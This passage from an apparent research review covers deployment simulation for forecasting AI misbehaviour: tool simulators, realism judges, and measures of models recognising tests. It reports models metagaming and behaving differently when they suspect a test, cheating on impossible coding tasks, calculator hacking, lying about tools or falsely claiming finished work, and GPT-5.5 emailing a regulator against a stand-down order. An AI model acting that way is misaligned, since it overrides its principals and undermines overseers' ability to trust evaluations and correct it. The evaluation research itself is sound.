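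The prefixes mattered less, probably because people used GPT-5.4 in much the same way as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting this after a major change in what a model can do. They also found that the typical rate varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions, but the finding suggests testers should use the most recent conversations available.

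### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one run, and testers often can't restore everything those calls depend on. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 act as a tool simulator. They tested it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on four aids:

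- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can also reproduce a temporary fault, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run a command on a copy of the files and return the real output.
- **A database of other tool calls and their results.** This shows the simulator what a particular tool's responses look like.
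- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the team gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a run and two possible endings in random order. One was the real ending and the other came from GPT-5.5 working with simulated tools. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the 50% expected from guessing.

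The judge assessed whether an ending looked real, not whether the tool results were correct. If the refund agent looks up order 4471 and the simulator invents a believable order for a different product, the judge may not notice, but the agent may make a different decision.

A weak judge would also produce a figure near 50%. Menon and Aranguri report in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* that language models tend to rate whichever transcript comes second as more realistic. A judge that always picked the second ending would be wrong half the time when the order is random, no matter how poor the simulation was. The 11.6% shows that this judge could detect a poor simulation, but a stronger judge might still detect the improved version.

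Comparing misbehaviour rates gives more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 answered its own Codex prefixes with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates matched those in real use to roughly within the margin of error. Williams and colleagues also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but do not report whether it did. Copying from the original run will help less if a new model takes a very different path.

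Some companies need much less realism. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests new agents with invented tool responses before customers see them. Nubank uses these tests to catch faults such as failed tool calls, without trying to reproduce real use perfectly.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how others might check or grade its work).

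| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Stated belief in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |

In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. OpenAI reports that the share classified as tests was 5.1%. Traditional tests often have obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also look like tests because users try out the model or ask for help with schoolwork.

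The detector's matching results on replayed and real chats are good evidence that replayed chats lack the usual signs of a test. They don't rule out that some model could tell the two apart, because the detector was given one conversation at a time and classified almost all of them as real.

Replays of ordinary conversations also contain few of the high-stakes situations that safety testers worry about. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes cases where something in the environment, such as an implausible tool result, makes a model suspect a test from cases where the task itself does.

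Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise each task in records of their institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation based on Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and the tools for another. Models shown a real run and a simulated one were close to chance at identifying the simulation, with a best score of 62%. But when the simulated task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model they tested could tell it from ordinary use more easily, often citing the high stakes.

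### Adding realism to a test

*LURE*, a method by Ivanov and Africa, also begins with real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LURE replays a recorded agent run and adds a test request at the end, and that the result is almost as realistic as genuine conversations. This lets a tester examine a rare or dangerous request in a believable setting. It can't show how often the resulting harm would occur, because the tester decides how often to make the request.

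Ahlqvist and colleagues worked on two methods for making Petri tests more realistic. In critique refinement, the model that runs the test drafts several versions of each message or tool result, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and chooses the one that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the model under test inside its actual coding program, such as Claude Code, so that the instructions and tool descriptions are genuine.

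The methods differ in how much of the test comes from real use:

| Method | From real use | Supplied by the tester or a model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | The conversation up to the user's latest message | Tool results, where needed |
| LURE | A recorded agent run | The final request |
| UK AI Security Institute's recreated tasks | A summary of the task | The user's messages and tool results |
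| DISH with recreated tasks | The user's first message and the coding program | Later messages and tool results |

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism with the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. A perfect imitation would score 50%. With critique refinement, the rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

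They also recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions, starting each with the user's original first message. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%, so these models identified the real session more than 80% of the time. The institute's best result of 62% came from older models and different transcripts, so the difference doesn't establish a trend, but a simulation that fooled older models may not fool newer ones.

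Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. In the original Petri tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. This typically happened when it had found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic tests did not create that situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. A tester who saw only the results might conclude that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it thinks a situation is real, without realizing that the situation had changed.

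It is still unclear how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri access to real instructions, tool descriptions and code. In tests where a model could cheat on an impossible coding task, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that it is in real use.

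Researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mistook real conversations for tests, especially harmful or unusual ones. A faithful replay of such a conversation should therefore make the model about as suspicious as the original did. To find out whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, a tester could add a sign of testing, such as an exam-style file name, to half of a set of replayed conversations and compare the two halves.

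### What the forecasts leave out

Deployment simulation covers only the next reply, so the forecast misses anything that happens later because the new model changed the direction of the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but found that this did not meaningfully improve the forecast.

The main study also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI removed identifying information and excluded conversations from business accounts, the API and Codex, as well as Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. Users can choose Temporary Chats for greater privacy, and may well ask more sensitive questions in them. OpenAI checked its forecasts on conversations selected in the same way, so the forecasts' accuracy on other conversations is unknown.

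Rare harms are another gap. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing even one case in a simulation of a million is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a large refund, a tester could draw half the sample from those, then give that half a total weight of 0.1% when calculating the overall rate. This works only if the tester knows which conversations are risky. It can't help with a new tool that no recorded conversation mentions.

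Grader errors can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The same grader measured both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a behaviour it can't detect would be missing from both. To detect deception, the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

All of this evidence comes from a developer studying its own models with private data. The developer published results that count against its method, including the 21-fold error, but outsiders can't repeat the main experiment.

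### A public substitute for private conversations

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to release their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the results with rates in real use.

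The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for people who have no private data, but they still have a high chance of choosing the wrong model.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add two more models and find that the errors vary between categories. The categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Replaying WildChat conversations did, however, produce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close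 to its real rate, even though the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the original messages.

External testers usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' tests, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error in measuring hidden uncertainty was about three times as large without the reasoning.

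Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). This is surprising, because Petri is meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, while most WildChat requests are ordinary. Common failings, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, may determine both rankings. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious harms. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out that bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.
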